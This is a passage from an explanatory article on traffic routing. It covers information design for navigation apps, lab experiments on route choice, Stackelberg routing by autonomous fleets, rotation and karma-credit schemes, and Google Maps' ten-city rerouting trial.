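It can happen even on series-parallel networks, where the original paradox cannot. Suppose drivers can reach a city by a bypass or through a village halfway. On each half of the village route there is a narrow street and a wide one. With x hundred cars on it, the bypass takes x minutes and a narrow street takes 2x, while a wide street always takes 10. There are three groups:

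- 200 drivers know only the bypass.
- 1,300 know the bypass, the first narrow street and the second wide one.
- 1,300 know the bypass, the first wide street and the second narrow one.

At equilibrium, 450 drivers from each of the larger groups go through the village, and every trip takes 19 minutes. A route using both narrow streets would take only 18 minutes, but no driver knows both streets. When the 200 drivers learn about them, they switch to that route. They add traffic to both streets, which pushes 150 drivers from each of the other groups back onto the bypass. The bypass now carries 100 more cars than before, since 300 joined it and 200 left, and all 2,800 trips take 20 minutes.

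Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the paradox is impossible, whatever the travel times, if and only if the network is a chain of parts joined end to end and every route through a part includes a road that no other route through that part uses. They note that few real networks have this form. If only one group lacks full knowledge and it then learns of every road, the paradox is also impossible in the broader class of series-parallel networks. Like Milchtaich's theorems on the original paradox, these results identify where harm is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

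### Laboratory evidence

Noussair and Qiao (2026), in *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, tested whether information helps people split between two routes. The experiment had 48 groups of six players, 36 in China and 12 in the United States. In each round, players on route A each paid one point per player on that route, and players on route B each paid two points per player on theirs. The best split is four on A and two on B, which costs everyone four points. This split is also an equilibrium, so the experiment measures how badly people coordinate, not how much they lose through selfishness.

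Each group played 40 rounds under each of three conditions, in varying order. Informed players learned after each round how many people had taken each route. The others saw only their own earnings, which included a random amount that hid the cost of the trip. The *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) give these average costs for the first two conditions each group played:

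| | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody informed | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Three of six informed | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Everyone informed | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Compared with giving no information, informing everyone raised the avoidable cost, the part above four points, by a fifth in the first ten rounds and lowered it by about two fifths in the last ten. Both differences are statistically significant, but they cancel out over all 40 rounds. The simulations in the appendices suggest that the cost rose at first because informed players moved to whichever route was better last time, which helps if a few of them do it but causes a new jam if all of them do. The fluctuations died down with practice.

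The long-run benefit of informing everyone was clear only in the Chinese groups. In the American groups, informing half the players gave the lowest costs, but 12 groups are too few to say much about the difference.

The players in this experiment learned about past traffic on roads that never changed. Signals about changing conditions are different because people can respond to them before they travel. In *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014), subjects had higher travel costs when they learned the conditions on two routes before choosing between them, which is possible in theory.

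Neither study used private recommendations, but *Persuade or Price?* (Lu, 2025) did, and compared them with a tax. Groups of five chose between two boxes in a good or bad state, which were equally likely. Box A was worth 30 points in the good state and 10 in the bad state. Box B was worth 30 points minus 5 for every player who chose it. The coordinator advised everyone to choose A in the good state. In the bad state, it advised two players to choose B and three to choose A, which is the efficient split. The scheme narrowly satisfies the obedience condition, because a player advised to choose A can expect 22.5 points by obeying and 21.25 by choosing B.

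Players followed 75 per cent of the recommendations. In the good state, the share choosing B fell from about 38 to 26 per cent under both the recommendations and the tax. But in the bad state, the average number of players on B rose from 1.73 to 2.49, above the efficient number of two. Lu thinks some players who were advised to take A were gambling that the state was bad and that the others would follow their recommendations.

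Lu concludes that a tax is more reliable, and reports that it raised welfare while the recommendations lowered it. The averages for the bad state do not support this very well. The tax reduced the number on B from 2 to 1.38, which is further from the efficient number than 2.49 is. Players without advice had come close to the efficient number in the bad state because they chose B about equally often in both states, much as telling drivers nothing happens to give the best split on blocked days in the road example. The paper is also inconsistent about whether these players could see the state before choosing. The experiment does show that real people can't be relied on to follow advice when obeying is only slightly better for them than disobeying. Google Maps' trial in ten cities is better evidence of whether drivers follow an app.

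### Comparing notes and learning over time

Private recommendations stop working if drivers share them. Under the best scheme for the blocked road, a driver sent to B is indifferent between the roads. Suppose he calls a friend who was sent to A. Together, the two recommendations raise the chance that B is blocked to 65 per cent. B would then take him 0.65 hours on average and A only 0.47, so he should switch to A. If all drivers pooled their recommendations, they would know for certain whether B was blocked, and the average travel time would return to half an hour.

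Drivers can learn the coordinator's rule without weakening the scheme, because the obedience condition already assumes that they know it. But the scheme stops saving time once they learn the state of the road. If B stayed clear or blocked for ten days at a time, every driver would know its condition after the first trip, because the travel times on both roads reveal it, so the scheme would save time on only one day in ten.

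A coordinator may also have to learn about road conditions from drivers. In *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (2020), it learns the condition of a risky road only when someone drives on it. If it tells everyone what it learns, drivers crowd onto the road when it is good, so those who try it first gain little. Telling only the drivers who took the risk can lead to shorter average travel times than telling everyone, depending on what drivers initially believe.

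Drivers may also disagree with the coordinator about how likely an incident is. If they thought B was blocked on 55 per cent of days instead of 50, those sent to B would prefer A. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) studies recommendations designed to work despite such differences. In the example, a scheme that drivers would follow even if they believed the 55 per cent figure sends 15.5 per cent of them to A on clear days and 67 per cent on blocked days. It raises the average trip only from 0.396 to 0.402 hours.

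### Rival services

A competing app that tells its users which road is quicker would be a greater threat. While it has few users, they take B on clear days and A on blocked days, and average 0.32 hours, compared with 0.396 for the first app's users. Drivers therefore have good reason to switch, but once they all have, the average rises to 0.5 hours.

Tavafoghi and colleagues prove that whenever several services with the same information compete for users in their two-road model, each ends up effectively disclosing everything and none can charge a fee. A service with no rivals may profit from giving the socially best recommendations, but not always. They offer the result for competing services as an economic explanation of why the major navigation apps are free and claim to show each user their best route.

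How much competition harms drivers depends on the roads. In their numerical example, drivers' average welfare is 1.91 with a public-spirited planner, 1.88 with a single service paid for by advertising, and 1.75 with competing services. The last figure appears to be a mistake, because their formula for full disclosure gives 1.875. With that correction, drivers would be almost as well off under competition as with a single private service, whereas on the blocked road competition would eliminate the whole gain.

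### Keeping to the rule

Even a coordinator without rivals has to keep to its scheme when departing from it would save time. On clear days it sends 14.6 per cent of drivers to the slower road, and could save time that morning by sending everyone to B. On blocked days it could save time by sending only half the drivers to A. If drivers come to expect such departures, the advice loses all its value.

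To see why, suppose the coordinator sends a share w of drivers to B on blocked days and everyone to B on clear days, and that a share z of the drivers sent to B take A instead. On clear days, A therefore carries a share z of the traffic and takes z hours. On blocked days, the coordinator chooses w so that half the traffic ends up on each road, so w(1 − z) = 1/2. A driver who is sent to B but takes A loses z hours on clear days and gains half an hour on blocked days. Since all drivers are sent to B on clear days but only a share w on blocked days, a driver sent to B is indifferent between the roads when z = w/2. Combining the two equations gives (w − 1)² = 0, so w = 1. The coordinator sends everyone to B every day, half the drivers ignore the advice, and the average trip takes half an hour, the same as with no advice.

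## Directing part of the traffic: fleets, rotation and credits

The operator of a fleet of autonomous cars chooses their routes itself, so it does not have to make following them worthwhile for every driver, as a navigation service that only gives advice does. A coordinator that controls a fraction *a* of the traffic can route those cars first and let the other drivers respond. Computer scientists call this Stackelberg routing, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who studied markets in which one firm moves before its rivals.

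On Pigou's roads, where everyone would otherwise spend an hour on the narrow road, a coordinator with up to half the drivers should send them all to the wide one. They still take an hour, the others take 1 − a hours, and total travel time is

(1 − a)² + a

| Share commanded | Minutes for commanded drivers | Minutes for the others | Total, hours | Total if the narrow road takes x⁴ hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
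| 0 | – | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 60 | 54 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 60 | 48 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 33% | 60 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

Directing a fifth of the drivers achieves 64 per cent of the possible saving, or 88 per cent if the narrow road takes x⁴ hours. Nobody is worse off than at equilibrium, but only drivers outside the coordinator's control gain.

### Filling the slowest roads first

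Roughgarden devised a method for assigning the coordinator's cars to any number of parallel roads. The coordinator computes the system optimum for all the traffic and ranks the roads by their travel times at that optimum. It then fills the slowest road up to its optimal flow, then the next slowest, until it has placed all its cars. It starts with the slow roads because selfish drivers will fill the quick ones without help.

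The method does not always find the best placement, which is NP-hard to compute even for parallel roads with affine travel-time functions. *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) credits Roughgarden with two guarantees for the method, neither of which can be tightened. Total travel time is at most 1/a times the optimum for any travel-time functions, and at most 4/(3 + a) times the optimum for affine ones.

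With control of a fifth of the traffic, a coordinator can lower the affine limit only to 1.25, from 4/3 without control. The worst case is a version of Pigou's network in which the wide road takes 0.8 hours, so a fifth of the drivers would choose it without being directed. If the coordinator sends its fifth there, those cars replace the drivers who would have gone anyway, and the total stays at 0.8, compared with 0.64 at the optimum.

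Controlling even a large share of the traffic can therefore be useless. On roads A and B from the first example, 1,000 of the 3,000 drivers choose B at equilibrium, so a coordinator achieves nothing unless it controls more than a third of the traffic. With 40 per cent, it can put 1,200 cars on B and save 2,400 of the 3,750 wasted minutes. It needs to control half the traffic to reach the optimum.

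The general limit of 1/a can be much higher. Suppose the coordinator controls a tenth of the drivers, the wide road takes an hour, and the narrow road takes almost no time until it carries nearly 90 per cent of the traffic, then slows abruptly to an hour. The selfish 90 per cent all take the narrow road, so everyone travels for an hour. Moving a few of them to the wide road would cut total travel time to little more than a tenth of its previous level.

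### Networks beyond parallel roads

On Braess's network, a coordinator that commands a fifth of the drivers does best by splitting them between the two old routes. Their trips then take 114 minutes and trips over the link take 108, compared with 120 at equilibrium, so even the commanded drivers gain. But the link remains quicker for everyone else, so they keep using it, and the coordinator reaches the optimum only if it commands every driver.

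Larger networks can be much worse. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that for any coordinated share of traffic below 100 per cent, and any number M, some network has a total travel time of at least M times the optimum, however the coordinator routes its cars.

The idea is easiest to see when the coordinator controls half the traffic. A quarter of all drivers are through traffic and must use k short roads in a row. Each short road also has its own group of local drivers, who can use either that road or a private one that always takes an hour. A short road takes no time when only through traffic uses it, and an hour when the whole local group uses it too. If all the locals took their private roads, the total travel time would be 0.75.

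However, locals lose nothing by using the short roads, so all those who choose their own routes use them. Locals make up three quarters of the traffic, so the coordinator can keep at most two thirds of them away. The rest add an average of 20 minutes to each short road. With 90 short roads, through traffic takes 30 hours, and total travel time is more than ten times the optimum.

This theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it is a poor guide to cities. As k grows, each local group shrinks, so delay on the short roads must rise ever more steeply with a few extra cars. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the price of anarchy cannot exceed 2.151 even without a coordinator. The network must also be enormous if the coordinator controls a large share of traffic. At 99 per cent, the construction needs about 400,000 short roads before the travel time of through traffic alone reaches ten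 times the optimal total.

On series-parallel networks with one origin and destination, a coordinator who controls a share a of the traffic can still keep total travel time within 1 + 1/a times the optimum by filling the slowest routes first. Bonifaci and colleagues credit this result to Chaitanya Swamy. They also extended the comparison with doubled traffic, showing that on any network a coordinator can keep total travel time no higher than the optimum for 1 + √(1 − a) times the traffic. That factor is 2 without control and 1.71 when the coordinator controls half the drivers.

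A simpler strategy, SCALE, sends each road a fraction a of its optimal flow. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) applies it to autonomous cars that share the road with human drivers. When the coordinator controls a fifth of the drivers in Pigou's example, SCALE sends only half of that fifth to the wide road, so the total travel time is 0.91 instead of the best strategy's 0.84. For affine functions, SCALE's total is always less than 12 per cent above that of the best strategy.

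Traffic can improve more when every driver is slightly considerate than when most drivers obey a coordinator. Po-An Chen and David Kempe showed that if every driver gives some fixed weight to others' travel time, the price of anarchy has a limit that holds on all networks, but no such limit exists if even a small fixed share of drivers are entirely selfish.

### Taking turns on the slow road

A coordinator that always sends its drivers down the slowest roads would have trouble keeping its passengers. When it commands 40 per cent of the drivers on roads A and B, its drivers take 31 minutes, one minute more than at equilibrium, while the others take 28. Researchers have proposed rotation, credits and priority as remedies. Their studies include proofs, simulations and an online experiment, but no trial on real roads.

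In *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy*, Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025) propose keeping traffic at the system optimum every day while rotating vehicles among routes until all those making the same trip have the same average travel time. On roads A and B, each driver alternates between trips of 25 and 32.5 minutes, averaging 28.75 minutes, compared with 30 at equilibrium.

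If the wide road on Pigou's network takes 1.2 hours, each driver can follow a five-day cycle, with three days on the narrow road, which takes 36 minutes, and two on the wide road, which takes 72. The driver then averages 50.4 minutes instead of 60. In both examples, any rerouting on a single day makes somebody worse off, but everyone gains over a full cycle, without any payments.

Hoffmann and colleagues prove that such a cycle always exists if the same drivers make the same trip every day and travel times depend only on how many of them take each route. In their proof, they list the day's slots on all the routes, one per driver, and move every driver down one slot each morning. With n drivers, each driver has had every slot once after n days.

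Cycles can often be shorter. In one example, 18 vehicles use three routes: four vehicles take 15 minutes, six take 14 and eight take 9. Each route carries an even number of vehicles, so moving each driver two places a day shortens the cycle from 18 days to nine. Dividing the drivers into groups shortens the cycles further. Eight drivers can alternate between 15 and 9 minutes, while the other ten follow a five-day cycle with three days at 14 minutes and two at 9. Everyone averages 12 minutes. Finding such groups is NP-hard in general.

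Taking equal turns does not help drivers whose trip becomes slower on average. In a simulation of Barcelona, this happened for 17.5 per cent of 2,078 origin-destination pairs, because the system optimum slowed these trips to save time elsewhere. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest allowing only traffic patterns that do not increase the average travel time of any pair, but they leave open how to compute them.

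The median cycle in Barcelona lasted 11 days, but one in twenty lasted more than 90 and the longest lasted 777. A more practical rule gives the quickest routes each morning to the drivers who have lost the most time so far. It does not guarantee exact equality, but it can handle changing demand and occasional drivers. In simulations of five networks, inequality between drivers fell to 3 to 16 per cent of its initial level after ten days. The measure squares time differences, so a typical difference shrank less, to roughly 17 to 40 per cent of its initial size.

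Little time was at stake in Barcelona, where the quickest and slowest routes differed by less than a minute for four pairs in five. The total travel times in the study imply a saving of 2.3 per cent, although its text gives 3 per cent.

The weakest condition is compliance, because a single driver can gain by leaving the scheme. On roads A and B, he can take A every day for 25 minutes while the others keep taking turns. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that nobody wants to leave and return to the slower equilibrium, but one driver's departure does not bring that equilibrium back. They mention expelling drivers who disobey, but an expelled driver could still take A every day. Rotation therefore needs cars whose passengers can't change the route, or some way to keep outsiders off the quick road.

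Rotation also needs many participants. If half the drivers on roads A and B joined, the coordinator would have to send all of them along B every day, so none would get a turn on A. Members average less than the equilibrium's 30 minutes only once more than three quarters of all drivers have joined, and even then outsiders take only 25 minutes.

### Credits for giving way

With fixed turns, a driver may be assigned the slow road on a day when his trip is urgent. The coordinator could ask drivers how urgent their trips are, but if it asked only once, they would all claim to be in a great hurry. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*, cite a 1980 theorem by the economist Aanund Hylland. He proved that for a single decision without payments, the only rules that are always Pareto efficient and give nobody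 a reason to lie amount to picking a person at random and granting his first choice.

Repeated trips offer a way round this. In a karma scheme, every driver starts with the same number of credits and bids them for the quick road or lane. The highest bidders get in and hand over credits, which the coordinator shares out at the end of the day. Nobody can buy or sell credits, so a driver who exaggerates his hurry today will have fewer when he really needs them.

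Suppose a coordinator admits half of Pigou's drivers to the narrow road each day, in rotation. Each driver is in a hurry on half his days, when a minute matters three times as much to him. If those minutes are counted three times, the average trip takes 120 minutes at equilibrium and 90 with rotation. It would take 75 if bidding always gave the narrow road to the drivers in a hurry.

*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed analysis, but for one bottleneck rather than a network of routes. Commuters choose when to leave and how much to bid for a fast lane that never has a queue. The paper proves that an equilibrium exists and that every type of commuter is better off in the long run than without the scheme, because commuters do no worse on the slow lane than before and everyone uses the fast lane on some days. It also proves that an equilibrium exists in which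 income does not affect how much commuters benefit. The fairness results assume that all commuters want to arrive at the same time.

In simulations with 9,000 commuters and a fifth of the capacity in the fast lane, karma bidding cut average queuing time by about 20 per cent, the same as the best toll on that lane. Elokda and colleagues (2025) point out that admitting drivers at random would reduce congestion just as much, provided the lane was full. Bidding does change who gets in. When a fifth of the commuters had high incomes, the toll gave them the entire fast lane and left the rest queuing for 37 minutes on average. Under karma, each income group got its proportional share of the lane.

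In the simulations, commuters who traveled when nobody else wanted the fast lane never needed to bid, so they gradually collected all the credits. Capping each person's balance solved this problem.

In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) tested karma on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They repeatedly paired the subjects at random to bid for a resource. Karma was almost a Pareto improvement over random allocation, even though people did not bid as the theory prescribes. This is encouraging evidence that people can use such a system, but the experiment did not test drivers, and the subjects' choices did not create any traffic.

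### Priority on lanes and at junctions

A coordinator can reward drivers with priority instead of money. In the 2025 karma paper's main example, drivers who stay in a highway's ordinary lanes earn credits that they can use to enter its priority lanes on a later day.

Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, study a model in which drivers on every road can pay to go ahead of those who have not paid. They prove that, with affine travel times, traffic is optimal if the fee on each road equals the external delay at the optimum. A single fee for all roads can leave the price of anarchy at 4/3.

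On Pigou's roads, the right fee is worth half an hour of a driver's time. Paying is voluntary, but at equilibrium every driver on the narrow road pays, because anyone who refused would wait behind the rest and lose half an hour. These drivers are as well off as under a compulsory toll, and without a refund none of them gains.

*Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (Kosay, Saltan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for autonomous intersections that uses neither money nor credits. At these intersections, a roadside computer schedules each car separately, usually in the order in which they request passage. A planner would shift the recorded request times according to each car's route, so that cars on overused routes wait longer and cars on other routes get through sooner.

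Delaying drivers acts like a toll that cannot be refunded, but saving other drivers time at junctions can serve as the refund. At the optimum on Pigou's roads, the planner could use junction schedules to delay cars on the narrow road by 15 minutes and speed up those on the wide road by 15. Every trip would then take 45 minutes, and no driver would have a reason to switch. This works only if cars on the wide road would otherwise wait at least 15 minutes at junctions.

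Kosay and colleagues prove that any set of adjustments leads to an essentially unique equilibrium, so the planner can predict the effects of the adjustments. In their simulations of the Sioux Falls network, realistic adjustments closed up to 71 per cent of the gap between equilibrium and optimum. They note that autonomous intersections are not yet widely used.

### A fleet that serves its own passengers

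A private operator has little reason to slow its customers down for the sake of other drivers. If it minimises only its own passengers' total travel time, it still takes account of the delay its cars cause one another, so on Pigou's roads it would send half its fleet to the wide road. When the fleet makes up a fifth of the traffic, its passengers average 57 minutes and other drivers take 54. Both groups gain on average, but total travel time falls only to 0.91, whereas a coordinator minimising everyone's travel time would reach 0.84 with the same fleet.

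On roads A and B, the difference between the two aims is greater.

| Share of traffic in the fleet | Total minutes, fleet serves everyone | Average fleet trip, fleet serves everyone | Total minutes, fleet serves its passengers | Average fleet trip, fleet serves its passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87,600 | 31 | 90,000 | 30 |
| 50% | 86,250 | 32.5 | 90,000 | 30 |
| 75% | 86,250 | 30 | 87,188 | 29.6 |
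| 100% | 86,250 | 28.75 | 86,250 | 28.75 |

A fleet that minimizes its own passengers' total travel time has no effect here until it makes up more than half the traffic. Before it can change anything, it must fill B with 1,000 of its own cars. Adding one more car to B then delays those 1,000 by a total of five minutes and saves each fleet car still on A a hundredth of a minute. This shortens the fleet's total travel time only if at least 500 of its cars remain on A.

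If the fleet made up exactly half the traffic, routing it to serve everyone would add 3,750 minutes an hour to its passengers' total travel time and save other drivers 7,500. A road authority could therefore pay the operator to route this way and still leave other drivers better off, if it could collect the money from them.

On badly designed networks, even the fleet's own passengers may have very long trips. Bonifaci and colleagues note that on networks like the one with the short roads, the fleet's total travel time can exceed any multiple of the optimal total for all traffic, whatever routes the fleet takes.

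Competition between fleets also reduces the gain, because each fleet ignores the delay it causes the others. A single fleet with all of Pigou's traffic would reach the optimum of 0.75. Two equal fleets would each send a third of their cars to the wide road, for a total of 0.78. Ten equal fleets would each send only an eleventh, for a total of 0.92.

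## Google Maps' rerouting trial in ten cities

Navigation apps already advise huge numbers of drivers every day, whereas rotation and credits exist mostly in models. In July 2026 Google published the results of a trial in ten American cities, in which Google Maps steered some drivers away from crowded roads to speed up traffic as a whole. Earlier simulations had suggested that this could save time, and that the apps' usual practice of giving each driver their own quickest route could slow traffic overall.

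### Counting part of the external delay

Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, simulated the morning rush hour in five cities. They inferred demand from mobile phone records and took the roads from OpenStreetMap, a public map built by volunteers. In their simulation, a routing service gives each driver the route with the lowest sum of

c(x) + λ·x·c′(x)

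The weight λ is the share of the external delay that the service counts. A weight of 0 produces the Wardrop equilibrium, and a weight of 1 produces the system optimum. The table gives the average trip times that Çolak and colleagues computed and the resulting price of anarchy.

| City | Minutes on empty roads | Minutes at equilibrium | Minutes at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
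| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 1.08 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 1.08 |
| Boston | 19.3 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 1.05 |
| Lisbon | 22.4 | 30.4 | 28.3 | 1.07 |
| Porto | 15.3 | 19.3 | 18.2 | 1.06 |

These ratios agree with the other estimates for whole cities, and Boston's is far below the peak of 1.30 for a single trip from Harvard Square. Like most of those estimates, they come from a model. The model's equilibrium travel times were longer overall than an online map provider's.

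A small weight λ achieves much of the saving. On Pigou's roads, drivers use the narrow road until x + λx reaches one hour, so that road carries 1/(1 + λ) of the traffic.

| Weight on external delay | Minutes on the narrow road | Minutes on the wide road | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 54.5 | 60 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 89% |
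| 1 | 30 | 60 | 100% |

With a weight of 0.1, the service achieves a third of the saving, and the drivers it sends to the wide road could have saved only five and a half minutes by taking the narrow one. The first drivers to move help most because the narrow road is most crowded when they leave it. Modest weights also achieved a large part of the saving in all five cities.

Çolak and colleagues found that more drivers would gain than lose, and that tens of thousands of vehicles could save ten minutes each. But the average gain was only one to three minutes, which most drivers would not notice because travel times ordinarily vary by more than that with weather, events and traffic lights.

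### When everyone gets the quickest route

Current apps generally give no weight to the delay a driver causes others. Before these apps existed, most drivers knew only the main roads. Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) describes a simulation of a freeway accident by Alexandre Bayen, then director of Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies. When a fifth of the drivers used apps, those drivers left the freeway for side streets that lacked the capacity for them, and queues at the exits backed up onto the freeway.

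Residents had already noticed the extra traffic. Sanders (2018), in *Why traffic apps make congestion worse*, reports that many cities were banning non-residents from certain streets at commuting hours and that some people put up fake detour signs. But Bayen said at the time that nobody had established whether apps made traffic better or worse across a whole region.

Apps can also help because drivers who choose routes by habit are not in equilibrium. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* cites a model of Rio de Janeiro during the 2016 Olympics in which drivers who kept to their usual routes took up to 7 per cent longer than under either selfish or socially optimal routing. Ordinary apps could have delivered most of the available saving there.

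Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They requested routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox and varied the share of cars that followed them. When all cars did, traffic used 4 to 14 per cent fewer road segments than when none did, and shifted towards highways and other main roads.

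In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell as the first drivers adopted an app, but the benefit usually stopped growing once 60 to 80 per cent of drivers used it. In Rome, widespread use of Bing Maps raised emissions by 9 per cent compared with no app, and Google Maps raised them by 2 per cent. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by about a fifth even when every car followed them.

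Two features of this simulation make its percentages uncertain. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for typical traffic on future dates, so the apps could not react to jams forming in the simulation, as they do on real roads. For drivers without an app, the simulator chose routes after multiplying the time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5. This makes them poor navigators, which probably exaggerates the benefit from the first drivers to use apps.

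Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, found that apps can also cause unnecessary queues. In their model of two routes with limited capacity, app users keep choosing the quicker route after it is full, as long as driving along it still takes less time than the alternative. The excess cars queue at the entrance, even though the two routes together could carry everyone. The model's travel times don't include the wait in this queue. An app that counted the wait would send some of those drivers to the other route.

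### Switching whole cities

Arora and Kreidieh (2026) of Google Research describe the trial in *The power of collaboration*. For each city, the team selected about 100 regularly congested road segments. On treatment days, the routing software penalized these segments when choosing routes. Trips that would have used them took another route if there was one with a similar travel time on similar types of road.

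The penalty works like a toll that only the software takes into account. It resembles Çolak's weight on external delay, but it applies to a few bad segments instead of the whole network. It requires much less information than a marginal-cost toll, since nobody has to compute the system optimum.

For six months, Google Maps alternated daily between the modified and the ordinary routing in each city. The trial changed the advice given for under 2 per cent of observed trips. Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, names Seattle, Salt Lake City, Chicago, Los Angeles and Atlanta among the ten cities.

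The trial compared whole days. Companies usually test a change to an app by comparing randomly chosen users with the rest, but that would have given the wrong answer here because both groups share the roads. Suppose an app sends a random tenth of the drivers on Pigou's roads to the wide road. They take 60 minutes and the others take 54, so the advice appears to add six minutes to a trip. In fact it lengthens nobody's trip, since everyone used to take 60 minutes, and it reduces the average to 54.6. Comparing whole days captures the benefit to drivers who received no new advice, including those who don't use the app.

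Alternating treatment days with ordinary days can understate the effect. A driver who discovers a good detour on a treatment day may take it again on the next ordinary day, as some commuters in Bangalore did after Kreindler's charges ended, and this makes the two kinds of day more alike.

### Slightly faster roads

| | Median effect, averaged over the cities |
|---|---|
| Speed on the targeted segments | about +2% |
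| Fuel consumption rate on the targeted segments | −0.5% to −1.0% |
| Speed on all affected segments | about +0.35% |
| Speed on all affected segments, morning and afternoon peaks | +0.5% |

The affected segments include those that received the diverted traffic. The team estimated the effects for all cities and hours together, so that data from other places could inform the estimates for places with little data. Arora and Kreidieh call the improvements statistically significant, though the estimates for all affected segments were less precise than those for the targeted ones.

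In Atlanta, the modified routing moved cars from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each of which gained only a little traffic. A small diversion like this can help overall because a congested road speeds up much more when it loses cars than a lightly used road slows down when it gains them. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, a road at capacity must lose 4 per cent of its traffic for its speed to rise by 2 per cent, but a road at one and a half times capacity must lose only 1.2 per cent.

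On roads A and B from the first example, rerouting 2 per cent of the traffic achieves nearly a quarter of the saving possible with perfect routing. If 60 of the 3,000 drivers move from A to B, trips take 29.4 minutes on A and 30.3 on B, compared with 30 on both roads at equilibrium. Total travel time falls by 846 minutes an hour, though each driver who moves has a trip 18 seconds longer.

The 1,000 drivers who were already on B lose 18 seconds too, although their advice has not changed. Drivers already on some of the roads that absorbed traffic in the trial may also have lost time. An average gain across all affected segments can include losses on some of them, so the trial does not establish a Pareto improvement. The rerouted drivers probably lost little time, since the software chose alternatives with similar travel times, but Arora and Kreidieh do not report how much their travel times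 changed.

### From speeds to hours

Higher speeds may not reduce total travel time, because drivers may travel farther. If the affected segments carried all of a city's traffic and 2 per cent of trips changed, those trips would have to become about 17 per cent longer to cancel a 0.35 per cent gain in speed. Since the affected segments carry only part of the traffic, a smaller detour would cancel the gain. An average over segments can also differ from an average over drivers, because drivers spend more of their time on busy roads.

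Total travel time probably fell, given how similar the alternative routes were. Roepel reports that travel times became 0.7 per cent shorter for cars on congested roads and takes this as proof that rerouting can reduce the total, but the figure covers only some drivers, so it cannot prove that. Any saving per driver was tiny. A speed gain of 0.35 per cent saves about six seconds on a half-hour trip made entirely on affected segments.

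The fuel results need similar care because a lower rate of consumption on a road does not mean less fuel per trip if the trip is longer, and the team estimated emissions instead of measuring them at the exhaust. Arora and Kreidieh extrapolate potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year, whereas Roepel gives about 1,000 tons per city.

The trial did not measure the price of anarchy, because the published results include no system optimum for these cities. Some of the gain may have come from moving drivers to routes that were actually quicker for them.

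Faster roads may also attract new trips. Streetsblog SF (2021) explains that when a city adds lanes, residents drive more and other people move in. Rerouting could have the same effect. The trial could not have detected much of this, because the improvement came and went from day to day, so drivers had no reason to plan extra trips or move house. Manhattan lost part of its initial gain in speed within months, despite the toll. Rerouting has no toll, so new trips could eventually use up more of the gain.

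### Who accepts a slower route

Drivers in the trial could still choose another route. Arora and Kreidieh report the share of trips that received different advice but not how many drivers followed it. A much smaller experiment in the Dutch city of Enschede provides evidence on whether people knowingly accept a slower route to help others.

For five weeks in early 2017, an app sent 28 commuters a route recommendation before they left for work. On two days a week it suggested a detour that would help to relieve congestion but take two to seven minutes longer, and on the other days it suggested their usual route. The commuters followed 31 per cent of the suggestions to take a detour and 88 per cent of the suggestions to take their usual route.

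Drivers accepted detours more often in a survey than on the road. An online questionnaire offered 211 drivers similar choices, and they accepted the detour in 57 per cent of the comparable answers. Respondents were more willing if the detour was short, if the message explained the detour's purpose, and if they scored as cooperative on a psychological test. Habitual drivers were less willing. None of these factors had a clear effect on the road, but the experiment had so few commuters that it could easily have missed one.

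The commuters' own statements about themselves were a better guide. Those who had said beforehand that they would take the detour did so 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the others. Of the 13 who gave reasons for refusing it, only three said that it took too long. Others saw no heavy traffic on their usual route, expected the detour to be busy as well or doubted that one car would make a difference. Nobody said that they didn't want to help, but few people would admit that. All 28 commuters had volunteered, so a random group of drivers might be less cooperative.

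Google asked much less of drivers. A driver who sees one recommended route, about as quick as the alternatives, may follow it without knowing that it helps anyone else. High compliance in such a trial would therefore be weak evidence that drivers are willing to help others.

### Planning around refusals

A coordinator can allow for drivers who will refuse its advice by asking more drivers than it needs. If it wants 60 drivers to move to road B and a third accept such advice, it has to ask 180. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (Bang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that accounts for refusals driver by driver. The method first computes the system optimum. It then uses a statistical model to estimate from past choices how likely each driver is to follow a given recommendation, and picks the set of recommendations whose expected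 result is closest to the optimum.

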